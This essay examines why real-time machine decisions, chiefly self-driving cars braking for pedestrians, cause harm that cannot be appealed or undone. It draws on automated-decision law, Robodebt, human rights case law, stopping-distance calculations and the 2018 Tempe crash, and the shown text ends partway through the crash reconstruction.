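# Irreversible harm and the absence of appeal in real-time machine decisions

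## What makes a machine decision irreversible and unappealable

Computers now make decisions about people in lending, welfare, immigration, share trading, medicine and driving. The law gives people a way to object to many of these decisions and get the outcome changed. Some decisions can't be challenged this way because the machine acts within a second or two and the injury that follows is permanent. Self-driving cars are the main example, and comparing one of their decisions with an ordinary decision by a bank is the easiest way to see what is unusual about them.

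Suppose that a British bank's software refuses a loan with no human involved. The applicant can try another bank or challenge the refusal. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI systems, the UK's amended data protection law requires the bank to give her information about the decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Those rules took effect on 5 February 2026, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter at the outset because it prohibits such decisions, with a few exceptions. But the prohibition applies only where no human had a meaningful part in the decision and the effects are legal or similarly significant, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. The EU's highest court has added that the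 decision-maker must tell the person which process and rules it actually applied, as the Icelandic government portal Ísland.is reports in *Obligation to inform in automatic decision-making* (2025).

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb in front of a car with an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. The software detects her and brakes. If it brakes in time, she may never learn that a machine decided anything. A self-driving car typically makes thousands of decisions bearing on human welfare in a single trip, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, and nearly all of them go unnoticed like this. If it brakes half a second late, the car hits her. She did not argue her case beforehand because she did not know there was a decision to be made. Afterwards, she or her family can complain to a regulator,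 press for an investigation and sue. They may get money and an explanation, and they may change how such cars behave next year. But they cannot get a different decision in her own case, which the loan applicant can still hope for.

### Decisions, appeals and redress

A real-time decision is one that a machine makes and carries out within a deadline set by events, usually too soon for a person to review the decision. The deadline matters more than the machine's speed. A bank's software may need only a second to decide, but the bank could take a week to answer. When a car is approaching a pedestrian, the car's speed and the pedestrian's position determine how much time there is to act.

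Irreversible harm is harm that no later act can undo for the person who suffered it, such as death or permanent injury. If a manufacturer corrects its software after a death, the correction may save many others, but the harm is still irreversible because it cannot be undone for the person who died.

An appeal is a procedure through which an affected person can have someone with authority review a decision and change it. Appeals also serve other purposes, such as giving a person a hearing. Contesting a decision is broader and means challenging it, or the rule behind it, by any recognised route, including an appeal, a lawsuit or a complaint to a regulator. Redress is the correction, compensation, explanation or apology a person receives after a wrong or a harm. The injured pedestrian can contest the braking and seek redress for it, but she has lost the chance to appeal, which is the only route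 to a changed outcome.

### The act, the harm and the policy

People often ask whether a machine decision "can be undone" without saying whether they mean the act, the harm, the policy or something else. The act is what the machine does, such as recording a refusal, placing an order or applying the brakes. The harm is what then happens to somebody. The policy is the standing choice to let this machine, with these settings, make decisions of this kind.

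Reversing a decision, or the policy behind it, often does not undo the harm. Software can release a car's brakes a moment after applying them, but it cannot undo a broken spine caused by the braking. A bank can withdraw a mortgage refusal in a minute, but by then the seller may have sold the house to somebody else. A carmaker can replace the braking software across a whole fleet, often with an over-the-air update, but this does nothing for the people already hit by cars running the old version.

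An appeal ordinarily challenges the machine's act. It repairs harm only to the extent that cancelling the act does, and it changes the policy behind the act only if whoever runs the machine treats the ruling as a reason to change it. After a car crash, an appeal cannot undo the harm, though it could still overturn the act or lead to a change in policy.

### Speed is only half of the problem

Sorting decisions by time for review and by whether anyone can reverse the harm gives four cases.

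| | Harm is largely reversible | Harm may be irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Events leave time for review** | A bank refuses a loan, and a reviewer later grants it | A state deports a person to a country where she faces imprisonment or death |
| **Events leave no time for review** | A trading program buys shares at an absurd price, and the exchange cancels the trade | A self-driving car brakes too late and kills a pedestrian |

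A decision made in real time can still leave room for correction. A share trade, for example, goes through in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to check it first, but the exchange can sometimes put both parties back roughly where they were.

A court can order a state to bring a deported person back, but it cannot undo what happened to her in the meantime. The law usually deals with this through suspensive effect, which bars the state from carrying out a decision while an appeal is pending. This works because a deportation can be delayed. A self-driving car about to crash cannot wait for an appeal, since not braking is also a decision that harms someone. The crash is therefore the only one of these cases in which the law can neither suspend the decision beforehand nor undo the harm afterwards.

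### Impossible to undo, or too costly to undo

"Irreversible" is hard to define, and most of the careful work on it comes from environmental law and philosophy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) begins *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* by noting that, because time runs one way, every loss is irreversible if described narrowly enough. An afternoon spent playing tennis can no longer be spent working. By the same reasoning, the loan refusal is irreversible because the applicant went without the money for a fortnight, and every decision in the table would belong in the right-hand column.

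Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversibility mean a change for the worse, of some magnitude, after which returning to the earlier state is impossible or at best extremely difficult on a timescale that matters. In *Irreversible Loss*, the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann (2022) also addresses the complaint that the notion is empty because all processes are irreversible, and offers a conception that avoids it.

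That still leaves two senses in play. Nobody can undo a death at any price. A developer who has built over a meadow can often restore it, but perhaps only at a price that no one will pay. Sunstein suspects that these lie on a continuum, where the useful question is what reversal would cost, and where the cost climbs until it is prohibitive and finally no sum would do. (Economists have a more technical usage, in which an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, such as money that a firm has spent on advertising and cannot recover.)

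The philosopher Neil Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each purely describes or partly evaluates. The same question applies to machine decisions. The claim that a wrong is too costly to undo, unlike the claim that a death is impossible to undo, depends on a judgment about what is worth paying for and whose costs count. Reopening ten thousand old loan files might be too expensive for the bank but well worth it to the people it wrongly refused. A company that calls its errors irreversible in the economic sense may only mean that correcting them would exceed its budget.

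Some losses fall awkwardly in between. A later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), includes losses for which something can be done but not enough, or for which outsiders can never know whether it was enough. An injury that leaves someone unable to walk again, for which she receives a large sum, seems to belong in this group. The strict definition of irreversible harm covers her injury anyway, because the payment does not restore the use of her legs.

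Two cautions from the 2008 paper also apply to machine decisions. First, a harm is not serious just because it is permanent. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but hardly calls for special precautions, whereas irreversibility tends to make an already grave harm worse. Second, every option may carry irreversible losses. In Sunstein's example, cutting fossil fuel use may mean more nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Similarly, a car that brakes hard for a shadow can injure the people in the car behind, so an engineer cannot use "avoid irreversible harm" alone to decide whether the car should brake.

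Economists draw one practical lesson from irreversibility, though it applies rather differently to the act and to the policy. Sunstein takes it from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. Logging is effectively final, so if better information about the forest's value is on its way, it is worth paying something to keep both options open until it arrives. Fisher later wrote that this "option value" exists when the costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible.

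A self-driving car one second away from a pedestrian faces an uncertain and irreversible decision, but it gains little by waiting. Its sensors may give it a slightly better estimate of where she is going, but meanwhile it uses up the distance it needs to stop. The policy of putting such cars on the road can be revised with much better information, because each month of driving brings evidence about how they perform. Keeping the policy easy to pause or withdraw is therefore valuable, and most valuable where the individual harms are permanent.

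### How regulators grade reversibility

Some governments already sort automated decisions this way. Canada has the most explicit scale, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which federal institutions must follow. Its 2023 text sets four impact levels and imposes heavier duties as a decision's effects become harder to reverse.

| Level | Typical effects of the decision | Human role | Who must approve the system |
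|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None required | Nobody |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | None required | Nobody |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), had kept the progression from "easily reversible" to "irreversible and perpetual". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes a final decision by a human as mandatory at the two highest levels.

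Permanence counts for less in practice than the wording of the impact levels suggests. Departments determine a system's level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. An earlier version distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration, but the October 2025 version treats these as two factors among several. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, of which the 20 questions on impact, including reversibility, carry at most 52. A system with the maximum score on every impact question and no other points would score 31%, which is Level II. A real system would also score points elsewhere, but an irreversible effect cannot raise a decision to Level IV on its own.

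A braking error that kills somebody clearly fits the directive's description of Level IV, which would require a human to make the final decision. Nobody could do that in the time available. The directive doesn't apply to braking, however, because it covers only administrative decisions that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* are matters like permits, benefits and entry to the country. The best-developed scale of reversibility therefore rests on the assumption that an official has time to decide.

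The European Union considers reversibility when deciding which AI systems need strict rules. Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can add new uses to one of the Act's lists of high-risk systems, for which the provisions start to apply on 2 December 2027. The criteria it must weigh include whether a human can override the system and, under Article 7(2)(i), how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed with the technical means available. Outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". Taken literally, this includes minor injuries, such as a bruise that heals in a week. The rule is much blunter than Canada's scale and harder for a manufacturer to argue around.

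Article 7(2)(k) of the EU AI Act also requires the Commission to consider what effective redress EU law already provides, excluding claims for damages. A right to sue for money afterwards therefore does not help to keep a system off the high-risk list. Cars mostly come under the EU's separate vehicle-approval law, but the reasoning applies equally to them.

### Robodebt and the question of degree

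Slow decisions with proper appeals can still be unsafe. Australia's Robodebt scheme was slow and its victims could appeal, but it did irreversible harm.

From 2015 the Australian government used an automated process to search for overpaid welfare benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported to the welfare agency. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no earnings would be treated as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and so would appear to owe money. The government then left it to her to prove otherwise. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised refunds of A$721 million.

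People who received these demands could appeal, and some won. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings but kept using the method against everybody else for more than two years. The royal commission under Catherine Holmes, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme.

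In Robodebt, the tribunal overturned individual debts while the policy continued. Refunds later reversed most of the financial harm but could not reverse the deaths. A harm can therefore be irreversible even when an appeal exists, and Robodebt differs from a crash only in degree.

A machine decision is irreversible and unappealable to the degree that its harm is already beyond repair when someone with authority could first change it. For most loan refusals, very little of the harm is beyond repair by then. For Robodebt, the irreparable harm was small at first and grew with every month of letters and debt collection. Officials could have kept it small by halting collection while they checked the method, but they did not use the time they had. The degree also depends on the injury. A pedestrian whose knee is bruised by a car will recover whether or not anyone reviews the car's braking, but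 if the car kills her, all the harm occurs before any review is possible, and even a diligent reviewer cannot undo it.

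## What an appeal does and what is lost without one

An appeal has at least six functions, and changing the outcome is only one of them. Some of the others are still possible after a fatal braking error, so a reviewer who cannot undo the death may still be worth having.

| Function of an appeal | After a wrongly refused loan | After a fatal braking error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the result | A reviewer grants the loan | Lost |
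| Halt the decision until someone has checked it | Seldom needed, since a refusal can usually stand for a few weeks | Lost |
| Hear the person | She tells the bank about her new job | Lost to her, though her relatives can speak at an inquest or trial |
| Obtain reasons | The bank explains the refusal | Survives if the car kept records |
| Discipline the decision-maker | Bank staff know that a reviewer may overrule them | Survives in part, through lawsuits and regulators |
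| Improve the rule | The bank changes how it scores applicants | Survives |

A hearing lets a loan applicant supply a fact the bank lacked and obliges the bank to take her account seriously. A pedestrian killed by a self-driving car gets neither benefit. Pedestrians as a group can speak at a public consultation before the cars arrive, but a consultation cannot supply facts about a particular moment, such as that a woman is about to run after her dog.

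The reasons for a decision are still useful when there is no appeal, but they serve a different purpose. The applicant wants them partly so that she can find the mistake and have the bank correct it, while the pedestrian's family can use them to sue or to know what happened.

The people who write and approve software may take more care if they expect lawsuits or a regulator's order, but the software itself does not respond to the prospect of being overruled by a tribunal. Lawsuits and orders put less consistent pressure on those people than appeals do. A bank whose reviewers overturn a fifth of its refusals soon learns that something is wrong, but fatal crashes are rare and the manufacturer learns about a single set of circumstances from each one.

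Improving the rule is the function of an appeal that is least lost without one, since the carmaker can still correct its software. But the carmaker could also settle the claim and change nothing, much as Australia's welfare department continued the Robodebt scheme after losing individual appeals.

### When there is time to stop

In *Čonka v. Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights considered what an appeal must offer when a decision is irreversible but can be delayed. In 1999 the police in Ghent summoned a group of Slovak Roma, supposedly to complete their asylum files, and arrested them when they came. Their lawyer heard about the arrests at 10.30 p.m. on 1 October, and Belgium flew them to Slovakia four days later. They could have asked Belgium's highest administrative court for an urgent stay, but the authorities had no legal duty to wait for its answer. The Court had to decide,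 among other issues, whether such a remedy was good enough.

Belgium had a serious argument against letting appeals suspend deportations automatically. Appeals to that court had once done so, and the government said people had lodged them in large numbers just to gain time. Parliament therefore abolished automatic suspension in 1991 and created an urgent procedure, in which a judge could summon the parties at a few hours' notice, even on a public holiday. The government reported that the court granted stays in about a quarter of urgent cases over two judicial years, and in about 11% in its Dutch-speaking division. The applicants put the success rate at 1.36%.

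The Strasbourg judges still found the remedy inadequate, partly because Belgian officials were not obliged to wait, though they may usually have done so. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an effective remedy, and the judges held that such a remedy must be able to prevent unlawful measures whose effects are "potentially irreversible". A judge with discretion over stays may wrongly refuse one and discover the mistake only when ruling on the full case. Even if that hardly ever happened, the judges said, the Convention gives a guarantee and not "a mere statement of intent or a practical arrangement".

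France had a similar gap at its airports. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), an Eritrean asylum seeker had applied to an urgent-applications judge, who had to rule within 48 hours. The application did not suspend his removal, although the government said that officials generally waited. The judge ruled against him, and he remained in France only because the Eritrean embassy refused him travel papers and the Strasbourg court then told France not to remove him. France later recognised him as a refugee. According to the European Database of Asylum Law's summary, the court objected that officials could lawfully remove someone before the judge had decided, even though the harm might be irreversible. An appeal must automatically suspend removal when the person has an arguable claim that removal would expose him to torture or similar treatment.

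Gebremedhin already had refugee status by the time he won, so the ruling did not correct his own case. But it led the French parliament to create, seven months later, a suspensive appeal for asylum seekers held at the border. Anafé, an association that assists people held there, had been demanding one since 1992 (Anafé, 2024). In *M.A. v. Belgium* (2020), a man won a court order suspending his removal to Sudan, but the Belgian authorities deported him anyway. The Strasbourg court found that this made his successful appeal ineffective.

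The EU's Court of Justice has applied the same principle to illness. According to a submission in the Atlas of Torture, a human rights database, the court requires that an appeal suspend removal where removal may expose a person to a serious risk of grave and irreversible decline in health.

The judges could demand a pause in all these cases because letting someone stay in the country a while longer does nobody irreparable harm, but emergency braking doesn't allow a pause.

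### What one more procedure is worth

American courts ask how much procedure a government owes someone before it takes something away. They usually apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical file and concluded that he had recovered. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court told judges to weigh three things:

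1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any further safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

Eldridge lost, mainly because he could have a full hearing later and would receive back pay if he won. The Court accepted that the wait was typically more than a year. In dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed. The majority treated the loss as fully reversible, though back pay could have reversed only part of it.

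The test can be written as an inequality, although judges do not actually calculate it. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision, p the chance of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, q the chance with the extra procedure, and C what the extra procedure costs. It is worth having if

(p − q) × L > C.

Suppose a car's software misjudges 2% of emergencies, and a remote reviewer with ten seconds to study the camera images would halve that rate. With ten seconds available, the error rate falls from p = 0.02 to q = 0.01, and the review is worth a lot because L is a human life. With only a second and a half, the car has stopped or hit the pedestrian before the reviewer can decide, so q equals p and the review has no value, however large L is. Making the car wait for the reviewer would raise q above p and give the review negative value.

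The severity of the harm, which normally justifies more procedure, therefore makes no difference when the procedure takes longer than the time available. But this rules out only review of the individual decision. The *Mathews* Court also said that judges should assess procedures by how they perform across the generality of cases. There is plenty of time to check the braking software months before release, and that check can reduce p in every later emergency.

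The US Constitution's due process guarantee binds governments, so a pedestrian could not use *Mathews* against a private carmaker. The case's reasoning is still useful because governments also have to make some decisions that cannot wait.

### Acting first and hearing the person later

In 1906, Chicago health inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold store had gone bad, and demanded the barrels so they could destroy them. The storage company refused to hand them over without a hearing, arguing that there was no emergency because the poultry could stay in the cold store while a court decided. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the city could destroy the food without a hearing. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the food was unfit, because their finding did not bind the court.

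This is a good model for decisions that cannot wait, but it works because the company stood to lose only the price of some poultry, which a court could award if the inspectors were wrong.

*Parratt v. Taylor* (1981) concerned an even smaller loss. Staff at a Nebraska prison lost hobby materials worth $23.50 that a prisoner had ordered by post. The Supreme Court held that the state's compensation procedure gave him all the process the Constitution required. The loss came from an employee's random and unauthorised act, so the state could not have known to hold a hearing beforehand.

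A braking error differs from the loss in *Parratt* because the prison staff departed from their instructions, while the car was running the software its maker had approved. Other cars running that software could make the same error in the same conditions. In *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Parratt* to losses caused by a state's established procedure rather than by an employee's failure to follow it. A fatal flaw in approved braking software looks more like an established procedure. Nobody knew beforehand that the car would hit this woman on this street, so the maker could not have given her a hearing, but it could have examined the software.

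The law on police force covers decisions made about as fast as a self-driving car's. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), Graham, a diabetic man having an insulin reaction, hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in, and Graham suffered injuries during the stop, including a broken foot. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for the split-second judgments that police often make.

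That allowance is for a frightened person with no time to think. The people who decided how a car should respond to a pedestrian had months, so it would be odd to excuse them because the car had only a second to react. Courts look beyond the moment of firing even when the shooter is human. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that soldiers who shot three IRA members in Gibraltar honestly believed they had to prevent a bombing, but found by ten votes to nine that the UK had violated the right to life because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court rejected a rule that kept judges from considering the events leading up to the moment of threat.

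### Whether a later remedy can suffice after a death

When a later hearing is enough, it is usually because something can still be returned to the person who lost it. Justice Harry Blackmun joined the *Parratt* judgment but wrote separately that he did not read it as applying to a loss of life or liberty. In *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), the Court declined to exempt liberty as a category, saying that the reasoning in *Parratt* could extend to it where an earlier hearing was truly impossible. The case concerned a man whom a Florida hospital had admitted as a voluntary patient when he could not give informed consent. The Court allowed his claim to proceed because the error was predictable and the state could have guarded against it.

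Here, "suffice" can mean either that a government has met its duty or that the victim has received a remedy. A court may find that the government has met its duty because nothing more was possible, even if the victim has received no remedy, as is the case when the victim is dead.

*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) lists five forms of redress: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition. Restitution means returning the person to the position she was in before the harm, and neither that nor rehabilitation is possible after a death. Compensation is still possible, but it goes to her relatives or estate. Satisfaction, such as an apology or official finding, also reaches other people, and a guarantee of non-repetition protects strangers.

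These remedies may help a family a great deal, and the prospect of paying for them may make manufacturers more careful. Pi and Proctor argue that AI regulation has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected redress, which is a fair complaint about wrongful refusals of housing or medical care. For fatal real-time decisions, prevention has to come first because it is the only safeguard that can help the person who would otherwise die.

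### Legal rights to contest automated decisions

Europe has two well-known provisions for people affected by automated decisions. Both suit the loan applicant much better than the pedestrian.

Article 22 of the GDPR bans significant decisions made solely by automated means, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

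Article 22 of the GDPR fits a braking error awkwardly. No human took part in the decision, and its effect on the pedestrian is plainly significant. But the GDPR covers only personal data, information about an identifiable person, and it is debatable whether a car processes any when it registers a moving shape the size of an adult. Stored video of the pedestrian's face is more clearly personal data. If the article does apply, only a specific law could permit the decision, because the pedestrian has no contract with the car's operator and has not consented. Any human intervention would come after the collision. The GDPR's examples are online credit applications and online recruitment, so its drafters probably did not have braking decisions in mind.

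The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the change would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticised it, and later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states had dropped the change from a first compromise draft. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force.

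The second provision is Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives a right to an explanation. As the European Commission's *Article 86* sets it out, a person can ask for the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it. It does not entitle her to have anyone change the decision, and it has several limits:

- It covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment.
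- It excludes point 2 of that annex, which deals with safety components of critical infrastructure, including the management of road traffic.
- Somebody must have taken the decision "on the basis of the output" of the AI system, which hardly describes a car that brakes by itself.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation comes first.

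The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the right's start date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

Article 2(2) excludes cars from most of the AI Act. It covers products under the laws listed in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's approval rules for motor vehicles. In the original text, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a high-risk system in such a product was subject to little more than the classification rule, a review clause and Articles 102 to 109. Those articles amend the product laws so that the Commission must take the AI Act's safety requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for vehicles. A car's braking system can thus count as high-risk, but the duties come through vehicle law. The provisions that applied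 did not include Article 86 or the right to complain to a regulator under Article 85.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Article 86 unchanged. It keeps cars in Section B, outside most of the Act, and moves machinery there too. The new Article 2(2) adds Article 110 and a new Article 60a to the provisions that apply to Section B products. Article 110 lets consumer groups bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, though carmakers have few duties under it. Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in these products, on a plan agreed with the authorities.

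Article 60a takes most of its conditions from Article 60(4), the Act's general rule on real-world testing. It carries over points (d) to (j) but omits the last condition, point (k), which requires that people be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The legislators may have left out point (k) because no car could satisfy it in an emergency. EU law requires reversibility when a company tests a recruitment tool on real applicants, but Article 60a does not require it for tests of self-driving cars on public roads.

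### UNESCO's demand for a human decision

UNESCO's voluntary *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) says in paragraph 26 that "final human determination should apply" where a decision's impact is irreversible or hard to reverse, or may involve life and death. Paragraph 36 adds that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems".

Requiring a human to have the last word on each decision that could cause irreversible harm is demanding but possible for a benefit claim or an organ transplant. In emergency braking, the machine would have to wait for a human to decide, and some people would die who would otherwise have lived. Putting a human supervisor in the car does not solve this problem, because she often cannot take in the danger and respond in time.

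A looser reading is that humans make the final determination when they approve the system and its rules. This has some support in paragraph 36, which allows humans to cede control "in limited contexts" if they remain responsible, and in paragraph 35, which says that oversight can be public as well as individual. It is the only reading that a self-driving car can satisfy, but it fits poorly with the word "final", since the car makes its decision long after the humans have made theirs. It also risks making the clause meaningless, because somebody approves every machine that goes on sale.

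The looser reading sets a requirement only if the approval resembles a decision about life and death. Whoever gives it would need to know roughly how often the car fails to brake for a pedestrian and in what conditions, and have the power to refuse. UNESCO also says people should be able to make submissions to someone who can "review and correct" a decision affecting their rights. A pedestrian can do that only before the car reaches her street, when the decision under review is whether to allow it there.

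## How quickly the chance to avoid a crash runs out

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 14 metres every second and needs about the same distance to stop once its brakes are fully on. The point of no return is the last moment when any available action would still prevent the harm. On a city street, this point can come less than a second after a pedestrian appears. By then, the car's speed and position, which someone could have reviewed much earlier, may have largely determined the outcome.

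### From sensor to brake

An automated driving system goes through six steps between a woman stepping into the road and the car stopping. Manufacturers rarely publish exact timings, so the times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Step | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene | 0.03 to 0.1 seconds |
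| Classifying | Software groups the readings into objects and labels each one, for example as a vehicle or a pedestrian | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds |
| Predicting | Software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds | A few hundredths of a second |
| Choosing | Software compares possible manoeuvres and picks one | A few hundredths of a second |
| Actuating | The brakes build up pressure | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds |
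| Vehicle response | The tyres slow the car | About 2 seconds from 50 km/h |

Slowing the car takes much longer than the steps before it, so a faster computer helps only up to a point. The times for classifying and predicting also assume that the software is right the first time. In practice, braking can be delayed by seconds because the software may need many observations to identify an object and predict its path, and because the car will not brake until the estimated danger passes a threshold that its maker has set.

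### Stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2b,

where v is its speed, t the reaction time before the brakes take hold, and b the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) with firm braking of 7 m/s², a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react compares with a system that takes 0.3 seconds as follows.

| | Reaction of 1.5 seconds | Reaction of 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
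| Distance covered before braking | 21 m | 4 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 14 m | 14 m |
| Total | 35 m | 18 m |
| Pedestrian 25 m ahead | Car hits her at about 42 km/h | Car stops 7 m short of her |

The slower driver has only about 4 metres left when the brakes take hold, which is why the car is still going so fast when it reaches her.

In this example, the car can stop in time only if the brakes take hold within about 0.8 seconds of the pedestrian appearing. During five seconds of human review, the car would travel 69 metres, almost three times the distance available.

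The 1.5-second figure is a convention, and people respond faster when the danger is more obvious. The robotaxi company Waymo (2022) argues that traditional methods overestimate human response times in situations that develop fast and underestimate them in slower ones. A comparison between a machine and a human driver therefore depends partly on the response time the analyst assumes for the human.

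Driving slower can shorten the stopping distance as much as reacting faster. At 30 km/h, the driver with the 1.5-second reaction needs about 17 metres to stop, slightly less than the fast system needs at 50 km/h, even though the driver takes five times as long to react.

### Inevitable collision states

A car that can no longer avoid a crash is in what roboticists call an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, define this as a state from which the vehicle eventually hits an obstacle, whatever sequence of steering and braking commands it follows.

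A car that can only brake and is heading straight for a stationary pedestrian will inevitably hit her once the distance to her is less than v²/2b, where v is the car's speed and b is its braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, that distance is 14 metres. If the car can also steer, shifting 1.5 metres sideways at a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.8 seconds, during which it travels 11 metres. Between 14 and 11 metres away, it can therefore no longer stop but can still swerve around her if there is clear space beside her. At 30 km/h, the car can leave braking until later than swerving, because it needs 5 metres to stop and 6.5 metres to swerve.

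Steven LaValle's robotics textbook illustrates *the region of inevitable collision* with a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. At low speeds this region is barely larger than the obstacle, but it becomes much larger as the vehicle speeds up.

The definition locates the point of no return exactly if the future movements of everyone nearby are known, but a car can only estimate them. If the planner allows for anything a pedestrian could physically do, it has to assume that almost anyone on the pavement might step out at any moment, and the car could hardly move along a busy street. If it plans only for what pedestrians will probably do, it may calculate that there is plenty of time when the point of no return has already passed. Some researchers settle for a weaker guarantee, that the vehicle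 will be stationary if a collision happens. That makes sense for a slow robot in a corridor, but a car that stops in a fast lane may still be hit from behind.

A car may also have to avoid people it can't yet see. Fraichard and Asama applied their idea to vehicles with limited sensors in places that may contain unexpected obstacles, and looked for motions that would always leave the vehicle able to avoid one. On a street, the car would have to treat the gap between two parked vans as though somebody might come out of it, and slow down before it detects anyone.

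### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) tries to make the problem manageable by limiting what a car must expect from other people. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. Its best-known rule sets the minimum safe distance behind another car:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2c.

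Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car takes t seconds to respond, in the worst case accelerating at a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car may brake at up to c. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. When the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance.

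Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and c is 8 m/s². The safe distance is then about 25 metres. If the rear car's maker assumes the car will brake at 7 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to about 12 metres. Both answers follow from the formula, but on a wet road where the tyres allow only 4 m/s², a car following at 12 metres is much too close.

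RSS requires a car to respond as soon as the gap falls below the safe distance, which is normally well before a collision becomes inevitable. It has similar rules for gaps at the side, junctions and places where people may be hidden from view. Because the rules assume that others behave within reasonable limits, a car can follow all of them and still hit someone who exceeds those limits. RSS is intended only to ensure that the car never causes a crash, because no car can be guaranteed never to be in one.

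The calculation also depends on the car measuring positions and speeds correctly. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a stationary object in the next lane, the car can follow the rules while driving straight towards where she is about to be. Something similar happened in Arizona in 2018.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to test self-driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had done. The sequence below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

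| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not on the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not on the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
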